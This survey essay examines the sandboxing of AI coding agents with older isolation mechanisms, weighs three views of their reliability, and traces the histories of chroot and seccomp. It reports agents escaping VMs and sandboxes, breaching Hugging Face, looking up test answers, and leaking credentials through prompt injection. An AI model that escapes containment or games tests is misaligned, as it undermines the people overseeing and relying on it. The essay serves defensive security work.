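# Old isolation mechanisms and AI agents: whether sandboxes built for other threats can be trusted

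## What isolation mechanisms do and what agents run in

An AI agent is an AI system that acts through tools, typically by running commands and writing files. Nobody reviews most of these commands beforehand, so agent makers offer sandboxes to run them in. A sandbox is an environment built from a policy and one or more isolation mechanisms, which are software or hardware that limits what a program can read, change or reach. Most of these mechanisms are older than AI agents, and their designers had other threats in mind.

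When a developer asks Claude Code, a coding agent from the AI company Anthropic, to fix a failing test on their laptop, the agent may decide to run the project's test suite. Claude Code first checks the command against its permission rules, which determine whether the command runs, fails or waits for the developer's approval. If the developer has turned the sandbox on, Claude Code then runs the command through an isolation mechanism of the operating system (Seatbelt on a Mac, bubblewrap on Linux). According to Anthropic, the command and every process it starts can write only to the project directory, a temporary directory and any directory the developer has added. Network traffic goes through a proxy, a relay program outside the sandbox, and the first connection to a new domain normally triggers a request for approval.

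Read access is less restricted. Anthropic's *Sandboxing*, an earlier version of the same guide, describes a default that lets an agent read the entire computer except for certain denied directories. This makes the network limits very important, because without them an agent under an attacker's influence could send out the developer's private keys. The network limits also depend on the write limits, because an agent that can write anywhere can alter system files to give itself network access.

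Claude Code's sandbox is off by default. It covers only shell commands, so the agent's own file tools and any local connectors to other software run outside it. When a command fails inside the sandbox, the agent may try it again outside. Depending on the settings, the retry needs approval from a person, approval from a second AI model, or no approval. To isolate everything, Anthropic recommends running all of Claude Code inside the sandbox software or a container.

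### From the kernel to the microVM

The test suite can act on the disk or the network only through the kernel, the core of the operating system. Programs use system calls to ask the kernel for services such as opening a file, starting a process or connecting to an address. According to the shayon.dev engineering blog post *Let's discuss sandbox isolation* (2026), Linux has roughly 340 system calls, with tens of millions of lines of C code behind them. A mistake anywhere in that code may let a program do what its permissions forbid. Security engineers use the term "attack surface" for all the code and interfaces that a confined program can reach and might exploit. Isolation mechanisms differ mostly in how much of the kernel they leave exposed to the program.

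The lightest isolation mechanisms restrict a process in place. With Seatbelt (on Apple's systems) and Landlock (on Linux), the kernel checks file access, among other things, against a policy. Seccomp, also on Linux, filters system calls. Docker's default seccomp filter blocks 40 to 50 of the 340 system calls. The roughly 300 it allows still run the same kernel code, so a flaw in one of them is as reachable as it would be without the filter.

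A container is a group of processes with a restricted view of the machine. It has its own file tree, process list and network connections, but shares the host's kernel. Docker is the best-known tool for making containers. Bubblewrap uses the same kernel feature, namespaces, to restrict what a single command can see, without the rest of Docker's machinery. Restricting the view doesn't fix flaws in the kernel, which is why a post on shayon.dev calls namespaces "visibility walls, not security boundaries". The post describes Docker with a seccomp filter as probably fine for code that its owner wrote and reviewed, but recommends something stronger for customers' code or AI-generated code.

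Google's gVisor is one such stronger option. It places a substitute kernel, an ordinary program written in a memory-safe language, between the confined code and the real kernel. The substitute handles around 200 system calls itself and needs only about 70 of the host's. An attacker would have to find a flaw in gVisor first and then a way out through those 70 calls. gVisor also slows some work down. Anthropic's *Securely deploying AI agents* reports that simple system calls take about twice as long and that work that constantly opens and closes files can take 10 to 200 times as long, while pure computation slows down hardly at all.

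A virtual machine, or guest, is a simulated computer with its own kernel that runs on a real computer, the host. The hypervisor is the software that runs virtual machines and keeps them apart, using features of the processor. An attacker who takes over the guest's kernel controls only the guest, but can still attack the hypervisor, the code that imitates disks and network cards for the guest, and the processor itself. A microVM is a virtual machine with few simulated devices, so it starts fast and exposes little code to attack. Amazon's Firecracker, the usual example, boots a microVM in under 125 milliseconds with less than 5 MiB of extra memory.

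People who work with these mechanisms disagree about which isolates best. According to shayon.dev, the microVM's hardware boundary gives the strongest guarantee. Anthropic rates both gVisor and virtual machines as excellent "with correct setup", but warns that a virtual machine is only as secure as its hypervisor and device code. Both sources warn that a program that cannot escape a microVM can still send out every secret inside it if the operator leaves outbound connections open.

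### Which agents run in what

Startup time explains much of why agent makers chose the isolation mechanisms they did. A coding agent may start dozens of short commands a minute. *Sandlock* (Wang and Zheng, 2026), a paper on a new sandbox for agents, puts bubblewrap's startup time at about 30 milliseconds, compared with 100 for Firecracker, 200 for gVisor and 300 for Docker. A developer would notice the longer delays. The light mechanisms also work directly on the files and tools already on the developer's laptop.

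Companies use heavier isolation when they run strangers' code on their own servers, or when users cannot judge whether a command is safe. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products*, published in May 2026, describes both cases. The chat service claude.ai executes code in gVisor on Anthropic's machines. Claude Cowork, an agent for office work on the user's own desktop, executes code in a full virtual machine under Apple's or Microsoft's hypervisor, because Anthropic does not expect an office worker to read shell commands. OpenAI's *Sandbox security* similarly advises outside developers to run agent workloads in isolated compute, such as virtual machines.

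The isolation mechanisms that coding agents use change quickly. In November 2025, OpenAI's coding agent Codex used Landlock and seccomp on Linux (Willison, 2025, *OpenAI Codex CLI Sandbox Implementation Analysis*). Since version 0.115, its Linux sandbox has used bubblewrap with seccomp, according to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*. The coding tool Cursor chose Seatbelt for macOS (Cursor, *Agent Sandboxing*). In November 2026 Cursor became Grok Build but kept its agent harness, the program that carries out the model's commands (Bonifacic, 2026, *Cursor has been officially Grok-ified*). The AI company xAI already had a terminal agent called Grok Build, and xAI's *Sandbox* lists Landlock and Seatbelt for it. According to Zed, its code editor pairs Seatbelt with bubblewrap.

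| Mechanism | First use | Year | Agent products | Source for the products |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| seccomp | Renting out idle processor time on Linux machines | 2005 (programmable filters from 2012) | Codex and Cursor on Linux; Claude Code on Linux as an optional extra | OpenAI, shayon.dev, Anthropic |
| Seatbelt | Confining system services in Mac OS X | 2007 | Claude Code, Codex, Cursor, Zed and xAI's terminal agent on macOS | Anthropic, OpenAI, Cursor, Zed, xAI |
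| Docker | Packaging and deploying server software | 2013 | Claude Code and Codex, as an optional outer boundary | Anthropic, OpenAI |
| bubblewrap | Desktop applications in the Flatpak format | 2016 | Claude Code, Codex and Zed on Linux | Anthropic, OpenAI, Zed |
| gVisor | Running untrusted code in Google's cloud | 2018 (public release) | Code execution in claude.ai | Anthropic |
| Firecracker | Short-lived customer functions in Amazon's cloud | 2018 | An option for companies that host Claude agents themselves | Anthropic |
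| Landlock | Letting ordinary Linux programs restrict themselves | 2021 | xAI's terminal agent and Cursor on Linux; Codex before version 0.115 | xAI, shayon.dev, Willison |

All seven are therefore older mechanisms that engineers designed before AI agents and now use to contain agents. A product that includes one may not be running it. Codex applies its sandbox in the default permissions mode, according to OpenAI's *Sandbox*, and Zed has had its sandbox on by default since version 1.14. Users of Claude Code and xAI's terminal agent have to switch the sandbox on.

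### What a mechanism is supposed to stop

Whether a mechanism is good enough depends on its threat model, a statement of which attackers it has to stop, what those attackers can do, and which dangers its designers leave out. For Sandlock, Wang and Zheng assume that the confined process may run code under an attacker's influence, including downloaded scripts and commands that a model generated. They trust the host's kernel, the sandbox's supervising program and the software that runs the agent. They exclude flaws in the kernel, leaks through side channels such as timing, attackers who already hold special privileges on the machine, and deliberate exhaustion of the kernel's resources. If confined code used a kernel flaw to gain access that Sandlock was supposed to deny, that would be an escape, but it would not contradict anything Wang and Zheng promised.

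A mechanism can fully satisfy its own threat model and still be unsafe when used for a new purpose. OpenAI's engineers found an example when they needed a sandbox for Codex on Windows. Windows gives processes and files an integrity level, and a process at a low level cannot write to a file at a higher one, which protects the user's files from less trusted programs. Wiesen's *Building a safe, effective sandbox to enable Codex on Windows* describes a plan to run Codex at the low level, relabel the project directory as low, and let Windows block writes everywhere else. Windows would have enforced the rule correctly, but the new label would have let every other low-integrity process on the machine write to the developer's source code, so the team dropped the plan.

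### Why the agent may run code from the start

To run code on a victim's machine, an attacker ordinarily needs a flaw in a server or a browser, or a person who opens the wrong attachment. A coding agent runs code as part of its normal work, since test suites, build tools and package installers are all programs. OpenAI says such jobs "previously required direct human execution". Anthropic gives Claude Code access to files, shell and network because coding agents have "limited usefulness" without it.

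It is hard to give an agent less access. Windows has a native sandbox, AppContainer, for applications that know in advance what they will need. Wiesen credits it with strong isolation but rejected it because Codex runs shells, Git, Python, package managers and whatever other programs the agent chooses. Windows Sandbox, Microsoft's disposable virtual machine, would have provided stronger isolation and run nearly any software. But it did not suit Codex, which has to work on the user's real files and tools, and the Home editions of Windows do not include it.

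Lists of forbidden commands are a weak substitute for isolation. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (Rashidi, 2026), a survey of 39 papers, describes a test of 1,709 such lists from GitHub. Between 69.0% and 98.6% of them proved fragile, depending on the kind of bypass. This is not very surprising, because an agent allowed to run a project's tests can run any code the project contains, including code the agent may have written itself.

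Anthropic found that users approved about 93% of permission prompts and paid less attention as they saw more of them. Its sandbox for Claude Code cut the number of prompts by 84%. So agent makers let the agent run nearly anything and limit what the running code can reach. This makes kernel flaws that only a program already on the machine can exploit more of a concern. On a one-person laptop, such flaws usually matter only after a break-in, but an agent's code is already running there, and the isolation mechanism is the first barrier in its way.

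### Three new attackers

Operators of shared computers have long dealt with hostile users and hostile programs. Anthropic sorts the risks of agents into misuse by the user, misbehavior by the model and attacks from outside. User misuse changes least for isolation mechanisms, since the owner of a laptop could always run a destructive command on it. Besides the user, three other parties are either new or have only recently taken an interest.

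One attacker is the person who writes injected text. Prompt injection means placing text where an agent will read it, such as in a project's instructions, a web page or a tool's output, to change what the agent does. This attacker doesn't need to write a malicious program, because the agent will write one. Training gives only partial protection. On a benchmark Anthropic cites, attacks on the model Claude Opus 4.7 succeeded about 0.1% of the time on a single attempt and 5 to 6% of the time after 100 attempts that adapted to its responses. The text can also arrive through the user. In an internal exercise in February 2026, a researcher at Anthropic got a colleague to paste in a prompt that looked like routine work but included a request to send cloud credentials to an outside address. Claude complied in 24 of 25 runs. Anthropic concluded that only the environment could have prevented the leak,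 by blocking the outgoing connection and keeping the credentials out of reach.

Another attacker is the agent itself, when it pursues its task by a forbidden route, with no outsider involved and perhaps no harmful aim. Anthropic has seen its models escape a sandbox to finish a job, and look up the answers to a coding test in the project's history. Rashidi cites a measurement that found harmless but unrequested actions at rates of up to 17.1% under realistic instructions. Sources disagree about how seriously to take this attacker. In February 2026 shayon.dev described the danger on a developer's laptop as an agent that is "mostly helpful but occasionally careless or confused". It considered Seatbelt or Landlock sufficient against such an agent and set kernel attacks aside. Three months later, Anthropic wrote that more capable models make fewer mistakes but are better at finding paths that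 nobody thought to forbid. If that is right, a laptop sandbox has to withstand something closer to a search for its weak points than to carelessness.

The last group is researchers and criminals attracted by a valuable target. There is clear evidence that researchers are interested. The hacking contest Pwn2Own opened a category for coding agents at its Berlin event in 2026, with Claude Code, Codex and Cursor as targets. Rashidi reports that contestants demonstrated real flaws in all three, and that one entry against Codex earned $40,000. Entries had to cross a security boundary during ordinary use; just making a model say something improper did not qualify. Several contestants brought flaws that the makers already knew about, which suggests that a fair number of people were looking for flaws in the same places.

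A contest provides little evidence of whether thieves are interested in attacking agents. We infer their interest from what an agent can reach (source code, passwords and the keys to cloud accounts) and from how few mechanisms protect these. A single serious flaw in bubblewrap could help attackers against all three of Claude Code, Codex and Zed on Linux.

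## Three views of what agents will do to older mechanisms

Security engineers disagree about how likely such a flaw is and how much it would matter. Those who hold the failure view expect agents to break the older mechanisms, because agents can search for flaws cheaply and without tiring. The surroundings view is that the mechanisms mostly work, and that the danger lies in policies, settings and trusted programs outside the sandbox. The repair view is that agents will find many flaws, but software owners can use agents too and fix the flaws first.

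### The failure view

The bluntest view is in Dinaburg (2026), *VMs won't contain cyber-capable agents*. Artem Dinaburg, of the security company Trail of Bits, asked OpenAI's model GPT 5.6-Cyber to escape from an ordinary virtual machine, and by Dinaburg's count it succeeded three times. Dinaburg concludes that nobody can now assume "a mere VM" will contain an advanced agent, and that operators should treat such agents as advanced persistent threats, the security term for skilled, well-funded attackers, often working for a government, who stay on one target for months. A defender has to assume that such an attacker will find whatever flaw is there, so it isn't enough to be a harder target than the neighbours, as it may be against a casual thief.

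The argument starts from the attack surface. A virtual machine that shares nothing with its host is of little use, because the user wants to see its screen, move files in and out and usually connect it to a network. Each of these needs code on the host, and that code may contain mistakes. Few people used to have the skill and patience to find such a mistake and build an escape on it. Dinaburg's agent worked for about twelve hours, abandoned the approaches that failed, and needed little help beyond someone restarting the machine. If persistence takes this little human effort, old and complicated software loses the accidental protection of having few people willing to read it.

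Others have reached the same conclusion. The cryptographer Bruce Schneier (2026), in *Using a VM to Contain an AI Agent*, endorsed Dinaburg's post with the words "It won't work". Abdollahi, Al Sadi and colleagues (2026), at Imperial College London and Microsoft, judge in *Airlock* that nearly every mechanism agent products now use is "not sufficient", including gVisor, seccomp, Landlock, Seatbelt and the hypervisors under microVMs. Some of the agents they cite as evidence exploited bugs, but others exploited misconfigurations, which are not flaws in the mechanisms themselves.

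Jarkko Sakkinen, who is building an agent sandbox on Landlock, worries more about how fast agents react than about how clever they are. A race is a mistake that allows something to change after a program checks it but before the program acts on it. Sakkinen thinks that a sandbox for an agent acting as an adversary must have no races.

Most people who expect failure want to give agents less code to attack. *AI エージェントを VM に入れれば安全か？* (Spiegel, 2026) quotes Dinaburg's advice to start with something like Firecracker, whose designers deliberately kept the attack surface small. GPT 5.6-Cyber crashed the machine under Firecracker but did not escape. In April 2026 Superuser, a magazine about open-source infrastructure, brought together four engineers from Ant Group, Google and NVIDIA to discuss why agents break the assumptions behind container security. The magazine reports growing support for Kata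 Containers, which was founded by one of the four engineers, Xu Wang, and puts a virtual machine around each container.

Edera's *Minimal Is No Longer Enough* argues that even a small hypervisor contains too much code, because the parts that imitate disks and network cards will have bugs, and these "will be found faster than they can be fixed". Firecracker's makers can fix individual bugs, but they cannot do without simulated devices. Edera sells an isolation product that has none, so it has a commercial interest in this conclusion. Its claim about the pace of discovery and repair is also a forecast, and people who run repair programmes are working on the opposite assumption.

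Abdollahi and colleagues assume that the agent will take over its own virtual machine and that the host may be hostile as well. Their design, Airlock, therefore puts the supervisor (the program that checks the agent's requests and holds its credentials) in a second virtual machine. The processor and a small layer of firmware isolate the two machines from each other and from the host. The agent's machine has no disk or network card, so every file access and connection goes through the supervisor's machine. On a development board, the prototype cut the throughput of network-style connections by 51 to 70%, which the researchers expect to matter little for typical agent work. Airlock still depends on the processor, the firmware and everything in the supervisor's machine, including a full kernel.

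### Mathematical proof as an answer

Some engineers want isolation software to be formally verified as well as small. Formal verification means that a computer has checked a mathematical proof that the code does what its specification states. The best-known verified kernel is seL4, which has about 10,000 lines of code, compared with tens of millions in Linux. Its proofs show that a component can change data or obtain information only as its permissions allow.

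In *Taming AI Agents with seL4*, Alhindi (2026) argues that a limit on an agent is only as strong as the code that enforces it, and that today's kernels, container software and proxies are too large to verify. Alhindi built a team of five agents that process a firm's invoices on the seL4 kernel. Each agent and each tool runs in its own compartment and can act only through capabilities, which are unforgeable permissions to use one particular thing. The agent that reads suppliers' email has a capability for the inbox but none for the bank, so a malicious email cannot make it pay anybody. On AgentDojo, a standard set of prompt-injection tests, capabilities cut the share of attacks that succeeded from 48% to 7%. Even when the attacker controlled the agent's code, the kernel blocked 73% of attacks.

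These figures are weaker evidence for verified kernels than they seem, because AgentDojo tests whether planted text can make an agent misuse its tools and contains no attacks on the kernel. The improvement therefore comes from narrow permissions, and a larger kernel that enforced the same permissions might have done as well. seL4 adds a reason to believe that the permissions will hold when somebody does attack the kernel. Alhindi notes that the proofs apply only to particular configurations, assume that the hardware works and that the machine started correctly, and do not cover leaks through timing. Capability checks also won't detect an agent approving a false invoice.

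Verified isolation has also reached the commercial cloud. In December 2025, Dominic Mulligan's *Nitro Isolation Engine* announced a formally verified component that keeps virtual machines apart on Amazon's newest servers with its own Arm-based processors. Mulligan names seL4 among the component's inspirations.

### The surroundings view

Wang and Zheng built their sandbox, Sandlock, from two older mechanisms, Landlock and seccomp. They think Linux already has suitable isolation mechanisms and that the problem is "deciding which policies should be enforced where".

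In one of Wang and Zheng's examples, installing a package requires network access and permission to write into the project, but the test run that follows should have neither. A single policy fixed in advance has to allow both for the whole job. Permission to contact one server can also be too broad, because an attacker may control other endpoints at the same address. Sandlock can therefore tighten the policy while the job is running. It can also split a task into stages, so that the stage that reads untrusted text has no network access and the stage with network access never receives that text. A stronger kernel would not help with either problem. But Wang and Zheng assume that the kernel is secure, so their work cannot be evidence of its security.

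Eilon Cohen, Dan Lisichkin and Ariel Fogel of the security company Pillar Security reached a similar position by attacking products. Fadilpašić (2026) reported their findings in July in *Top AI coding agents can be easy victims to sandbox escapes*. The findings concern agents that stay inside the sandbox and write a file there, which a trusted program outside then acts on. The researchers conclude that the damage an agent can do "includes everything the agent can write that the host later trusts". This is awkward for a coding agent, whose job is to write files that the developer's other tools will use.

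The best evidence that the mechanisms themselves are reliable comes from Anthropic, which runs them at scale. It reported in May 2026 that the hypervisor, seccomp and gVisor had been dependable across its products, but that a proxy it had written itself had failed. The proxy allowed traffic to Anthropic's own servers, which the product needed to work. A malicious file led Claude to upload the user's documents to an attacker's account on those servers. In Anthropic's words, "The sandbox worked perfectly, and yet the data was exfiltrated." Its engineers advise others to be wary of custom components, because the standard ones have survived far more attacks. Still, this is one company's experience, and it includes only the failures that somebody noticed.

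People who hold this view also use proof, but they apply it to the policy. *What we have learned applying formal methods to control AI agents* (Alex Watson, 2026) describes such work on OpenShell, NVIDIA's software for running agents under a policy. The policy is translated into logical formulas and checked with a solver, a program that searches for ways to make formulas true. For example, the solver can check whether a proposed change would permit any request that the old policy forbade. If it shows that no such request exists, nobody has to compare the two versions by eye. This check covers the policy as written, so a mechanism must still enforce the policy correctly.

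### The repair view

On the repair view, finding a flaw is good news as long as the software's owner learns of it first. The owner has the source code and can run an attacking agent before each release. Each fix protects everyone who installs the update, even from attackers who already knew of the flaw and were saving it for later. Anthropic's trust in old mechanisms rests partly on this reasoning, since years of attack made them dependable only because somebody repaired the flaws that attackers found.

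OpenAI's Patch the Planet applies the idea to open-source software, using AI models to find flaws in bulk and get them fixed. In August, Vercel (2026), a cloud company whose sandbox runs on Firecracker, offered researchers up to $1 million for escapes from that sandbox. It says defenders have "first-mover advantage, but it won't last forever", and it promised to turn the findings into permanent protections.

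OpenAI has also tried to repair its own sandboxes. According to The Hacker News' *OpenAI AI Agents Demonstrate VM Escapes and Secret Cross-Sandbox Communication* (2026), the company paused training of its most powerful models in late September, after an agent used a misconfiguration to reach an outside chatbot. It then had agents attack its research environments. They escaped from virtual machines, found several unexpected routes to the internet, and discovered a critical, previously unknown flaw in Brotli, a widely used compression library from Google. Fixes for Brotli and several affected programs followed, and OpenAI resumed training on October 1 with stronger containment. It has set aside computing power to continue the attacks.

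This is a strong demonstration of the repair view, but OpenAI was not willing to rely on repair alone. When it resumed training, it also cut off live internet access, which it says will stay off "until advances in these safeguards justify broader internet access".

### Where the views overlap

In July 2026 OpenAI's agents broke out of a test environment and into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. All three camps can cite this incident. The Stack reports that OpenAI had chosen microVMs for its sandboxes because containers share the host's kernel. The agents got out through a flaw in the proxy for software packages, their only permitted way out, which supports the surroundings view. But Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that on July 19 OpenAI's agents also exploited a Linux flaw on a machine underneath the test environment and took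 full control of that machine, which supports the failure view. That Linux flaw had recently become public, so patching it sooner might have stopped them.

People who hold one of these views also accept parts of the others. Dinaburg ran the trial as part of Patch the Planet and told the developers about a flaw it uncovered. Dinaburg also recommends narrow permissions, logging, a fresh environment for each use and a Linux distribution with rapid updates. Together, these measures cover most of what the other two camps want. In a comparison of 14 agent sandboxes, Pillar Security grants that a kernel flaw breaks a container's boundary and rates microVMs as the strongest isolation. Vercel concedes that an agent need not leave its virtual machine if the designers forgot one network path. About six weeks after Vercel's challenge closed, the security startup AIR reported such a problem, a flaw in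 the sandbox's network filtering that could let data out (Smalley, 2026, *Sandbox vulnerability gives rogue AI agents a path to escape*).

Many engineers recommend combining defences. In *Layered sandboxing for AI agents*, written for the software company Red Hat, Geiger (2026) writes that no single sandbox technology covers the whole threat, and pairs virtual machines with OpenShell's policies. In a keynote for the seL4 Summit (2026), Anjana Rajan similarly warns verification researchers that every component can behave exactly as proved while the system as a whole stays unpredictable.

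One result about pKVM, the hypervisor that isolates virtual machines on Android, can support two views. *Combining Agentic AI and Lightweight Formal Methods To Find Bugs* (2026) describes an agent, built on Codex, that wrote precise specifications of what pKVM should do and used them to look for bugs. It found four substantial, previously unknown bugs, including some that could leak a guest's memory or corrupt the hypervisor's. Small, security-critical code in production still had serious flaws, as the failure view would suggest, but an agent working for the defenders found them.

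### Four questions that divide them

Even someone who recommends all of these defences has to decide which to fund first. That decision depends on four questions, and the three views differ on them.

| Question | What to expect if the failure view is right | What to expect if the surroundings view is right | What to expect if the repair view is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does history predict what agents will do? | New uses of old mechanisms brought serious escapes for years, and agents bring more of them sooner | Past break-ins came mostly through bad settings and added parts, and so do those by agents | Serious flaws became rarer and harder to find after a period of heavy attack |
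| Does the mechanism fail, or what surrounds it? | Agents escape through kernels and hypervisors even when the operator has set everything up correctly | Nearly all incidents involve a permitted path or a trusted program outside | Both fail at first, but the same kind of failure seldom returns |
| Does repair keep pace with discovery? | Agents keep finding escapes from fully updated systems | Kernel repairs hardly change the number of incidents | Each new search of the same code finds less and costs more, and fixes arrive before attacks |
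| What evidence warrants trust? | Small size and proof predict which mechanisms survive; long use does not | Tests of the whole product predict incidents better than the choice of mechanism does | Frequent attacks by invited testers, followed by fast fixes, predict which mechanisms survive |

Past flaw counts are hard to interpret because the number of flaws found in a year depends on how hard people look. A rising count may mean that a mechanism is bad or that more people are examining it. Selection also skews the record, because the mechanisms that Anthropic calls battle-tested are the ones engineers kept, and those that failed badly are mostly out of use. Finally, past attackers were people, and their skills were scarce. Agents remove that scarcity for both attackers and defenders, so the change does not clearly favour either.

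Whether the mechanism or its surroundings failed depends partly on what counts as a mechanism. Alhindi writes that "what failed was the limit" in the July incident, where the limit was a proxy. Anthropic counts its own failed proxy among the custom parts around the standard mechanisms. Both proxies limited what a program could reach, so both were isolation mechanisms, but Anthropic's was new. A fair count of failures has to separate new mechanisms from older ones. Even then, a low number of kernel escapes would be weak evidence that the kernel is secure, because an attacker with an easier way out has no reason to attack the kernel. Incidents in which the operator had already closed the easier routes would be better evidence.

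To repair a flaw before attackers exploit it, someone on the defending side must find it, the owner must fix it, and each operator must install the fix. A bounty can speed up the finding and perhaps the fixing, but not the installation. Publishing a flaw may even put unpatched machines at greater risk, because it tells attackers where to look. People can therefore agree about how many flaws agents will find and still disagree about who benefits.

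Disagreement about evidence is the most practical of the four, because an operator has to choose a sandbox before the other questions have answers. Willison (2026) complains that makers rarely document their sandboxes thoroughly, which makes it hard to know how far to trust a sandbox. Someone who fears kernel flaws will want the maker to state which parts of the kernel an agent can reach, while someone who worries about the sandbox's surroundings will ask which outside programs read the agent's files. *Can AI agents escape their sandboxes?* presents a benchmark from the UK AI Security Institute for safely testing whether agents can break out of containers. A good result would reassure somebody who holds the repair view more than somebody who holds the failure view, who would point out that the next model may be better at escaping.

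## How chroot, namespaces and containers came to hold hostile code

How older isolation mechanisms fared when people put them to other new uses is some evidence of whether agents will break them. In well-documented cases from Unix and Linux, chroot, seccomp, user namespaces and Docker all ended up confining programs that their designers did not have in mind, and researchers found serious flaws in or around all four. The developers in charge of each reacted in very different ways.

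### Chroot and the jail

Chroot is a Unix system call that changes which directory a process uses as the top of the file tree. If an administrator sets the top to /guests, a process that opens /notes gets /guests/notes.

The chroot call first appeared in the Seventh Edition of Unix, which Bell Labs released in 1979. For years the literature dated it later. *Jails* (Kamp and Watson, 2000) quotes Marshall Kirk McKusick, an early developer of Berkeley's Unix (BSD), who believed that Bill Joy had added chroot in March 1982. In *Whither chroot?* (2020), Warner Losh, a developer of the operating system FreeBSD, compared the old source code and found identical lines in the 1979 version. Joy had only moved them to another file. Losh corrected FreeBSD's manual with McKusick's agreement (*svn commit*, 2020). McKusick's account of chroot's purpose still stands. Joy probably used it to build a new release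 of BSD from only the files in that release's own directory, and McKusick remembered no other early use. *What chroot() is really for* (Edge, 2007) lists similar jobs: installing systems, debugging, and running programs that need old libraries.

In July 1983, administrators on Usenet, an early network of discussion groups, debated using chroot to confine guest users. Harris (1983), in *Security*, warned that the 1979 version could not hold a user in a restricted directory at all, but that newer versions of Unix had fixed this. Watt (1983), in *Security*, liked the idea because it would keep guests away from the main system's data. But Watt pointed out that guests with their own file tree would still compete for the same processor, and that a guest with administrator rights could stop other people's programs. Watt thought it simpler to run a second copy of the operating system in a virtual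 machine, which is close to what many engineers recommend for agents today.

People used chroot as a jail anyway. In 1991 Bill Cheswick, a researcher at AT&T, built a "chroot 'Jail'" to watch an intruder, according to Klara Systems' *FreeBSD Jails the Beginning of FreeBSD Containers*. File servers that let people download without an account came to rely on chroot to keep them out of the rest of the machine, so anyone on the internet could now be an attacker.

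Over the years, people found several ways out of chroot. Kamp and Watson sort them into three classes, all possible because chroot did not enforce the new top directory strictly enough. USENIX's *Chroot*, a slide from Cheswick's 2003 talk, adds that a program running as root (the administrator account) can escape. Even a program that stays inside can use the network, fill the disk and probe the kernel for flaws. Chroot only limits which files a program can name, so these last problems are not really flaws in it.

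Linux's developers refused to turn chroot into a security mechanism. Edge reports that a patch proposed in 2007 to close one well-known escape would have violated the published standard and broken ordinary uses of chroot, and that a privileged process had countless other ways out. In *Chroot bug*, the kernel developer Alan Cox (2007) wrote that chroot "is not and never has been a security tool". The current Linux manual page, *chroot(2)*, says the call is "not intended to be used for any kind of security purpose". Edge does allow that confining a server without root rights to its own directory can limit the damage from a break-in, as long as nothing in that directory helps the intruder become root.

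FreeBSD's developers built a stronger mechanism on top of chroot. In the late 1990s, Derrick Woolworth ran a web-hosting company whose customers needed different versions of the same server software, so Woolworth had to keep many machines that were almost idle. According to Klara Systems, Woolworth paid the FreeBSD developer Poul-Henning Kamp to find a way to divide up one machine, in return for a year's exclusive use of the result. This became the jail, which FreeBSD 4.0 included in 2000.

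A jail limits file access with chroot, plus new code that blocks the known escapes. It also ties the confined processes to a single network address and hides every process outside the jail from them. Deciding what root could do inside a jail was the most tedious part of the work, because each customer wanted to administer their own. The kernel checked for root rights in about 260 places. The developers reviewed them all by hand and let a jailed root pass only about 35. A jailed root will fail any check added later unless the programmer chooses to allow it. The jail took only about 400 lines of new code.

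Kamp and Watson considered splitting root's power into many small permissions instead, but they thought administrators would set them wrong or give up and allow everything. They also noticed that permissions that look separate often give the same power. For example, a backup program allowed to read every file can read the system's keys and use them to become any user. Agent makers have the same problem when they let an agent read a whole laptop.

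From the start, the jail's stated attackers were hosting customers who might spy on each other or on the host. Kamp and Watson list what it does not stop, such as hidden communication between jails or one jail slowing down the others. One early user put a badly written, often defaced web application in a jail and ran a program outside it that replaced the jail with a clean copy after each defacement. This limited the damage to a few seconds each time, even though the application stayed as vulnerable as before.

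### Seccomp

Seccomp was designed from the beginning to confine strangers' code, but much simpler code than it confines now. The Linux kernel developer Andrea Arcangeli wrote it for a side business, CPUShare, that would let people rent out their computers' idle time. LWN's *Securely renting out your CPU with Linux*, from January 2005, explains that a process in seccomp mode could do little more than read and write through connections that were already open, and exit. If it made almost any other system call, the kernel killed it.

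Other developers objected that an existing debugging feature could do the same job. Arcangeli preferred seccomp because its patch was small enough to check easily. In the note with the patch, Arcangeli promised to remove seccomp if CPUShare failed and nobody else had started using it for similar purposes. According to Kerrisk's *Using seccomp to limit the kernel attack surface* (2019), Linux 2.6.12 included seccomp later that year.

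CPUShare never became popular, and by early 2009 seccomp probably had no users (Corbet 2009, *Seccomp and sandboxing*). But Google was interested in using it in its Chrome browser. Browsers constantly run code from strangers, and Google wanted to confine that code in case it exploited a flaw in Chrome.

Around this time Chris Evans found a flaw in seccomp. On 64-bit PCs, the kernel could mistake one system call for another, which let a local program get around seccomp's restrictions. Ubuntu's *CVE-2009-0835* (2009) lists Linux 2.6.28.7 and earlier as affected. Teo (2009), in *CVE request*, calls the fix simple. When the fix came up for inclusion in the kernel, Linus Torvalds, who leads Linux development, wondered whether anyone actually used seccomp. Gutschke (2009), in *[PATCH 2/2] x86-64*, answered that Google was working on a sandbox for Chrome that would use it.

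This flaw casts some doubt on the idea that small code is safe, since Arcangeli had argued for seccomp because it was easy to check. Most likely, few people had checked the code because nobody used it. Evans had a reason to look, since *Introducing Chrome's next-generation Linux sandbox* (2012) names Evans among the people who made Chrome's sandbox possible.

Chrome needed more than the few system calls that seccomp allowed. Corbet describes a slow, awkward workaround in which a monitor process made the other calls for the confined code. Google's Adam Langley proposed a list of permitted calls. Ingo Molnar, another kernel developer, suggested building a filter from the kernel's tracing tools. James Morris complained that developers were improvising yet another security scheme "without a well-formed threat model".

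Will Drewry's version, which joined Linux in 2012, lets a program give the kernel a small filter. The kernel runs the filter on the number and arguments of each system call, and the result determines whether it allows the call, refuses it or kills the process. The filter language came from tcpdump, a tool for watching network traffic. It has no loops, so a filter always finishes. A filter also cannot read a file name, because the argument gives only the name's address in memory. This is deliberate, because confined code could otherwise change the name between the check and the use. Sakkinen worries about the same kind of race in agent sandboxes.

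To make up for what the filter cannot do, Chrome's developers added a helper process that opens files for the confined code, and they kept an older layer that removes access to the file system, the network and other processes. The filter was meant to keep an attacker who had already taken over part of the browser away from the kernel. In November 2012, Chromium's *A safer playground for your Linux and Chrome OS renderers* announced the filter for the stable version of Chrome on 64-bit Linux and Chrome OS. The developers have since deleted their sandbox based on the original seccomp, according to Chromium's *Linux Sandboxing*.

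Using seccomp for a new purpose in Chrome clearly improved it. Google's engineers found a flaw, pushed for a more practical design and kept using seccomp. Without Chrome, Arcangeli might well have removed it. By 2023 Docker, gVisor, Firecracker and Kubernetes (a system for managing containers on many machines) all used it, according to *Programmable System Call Security with eBPF* (2023).

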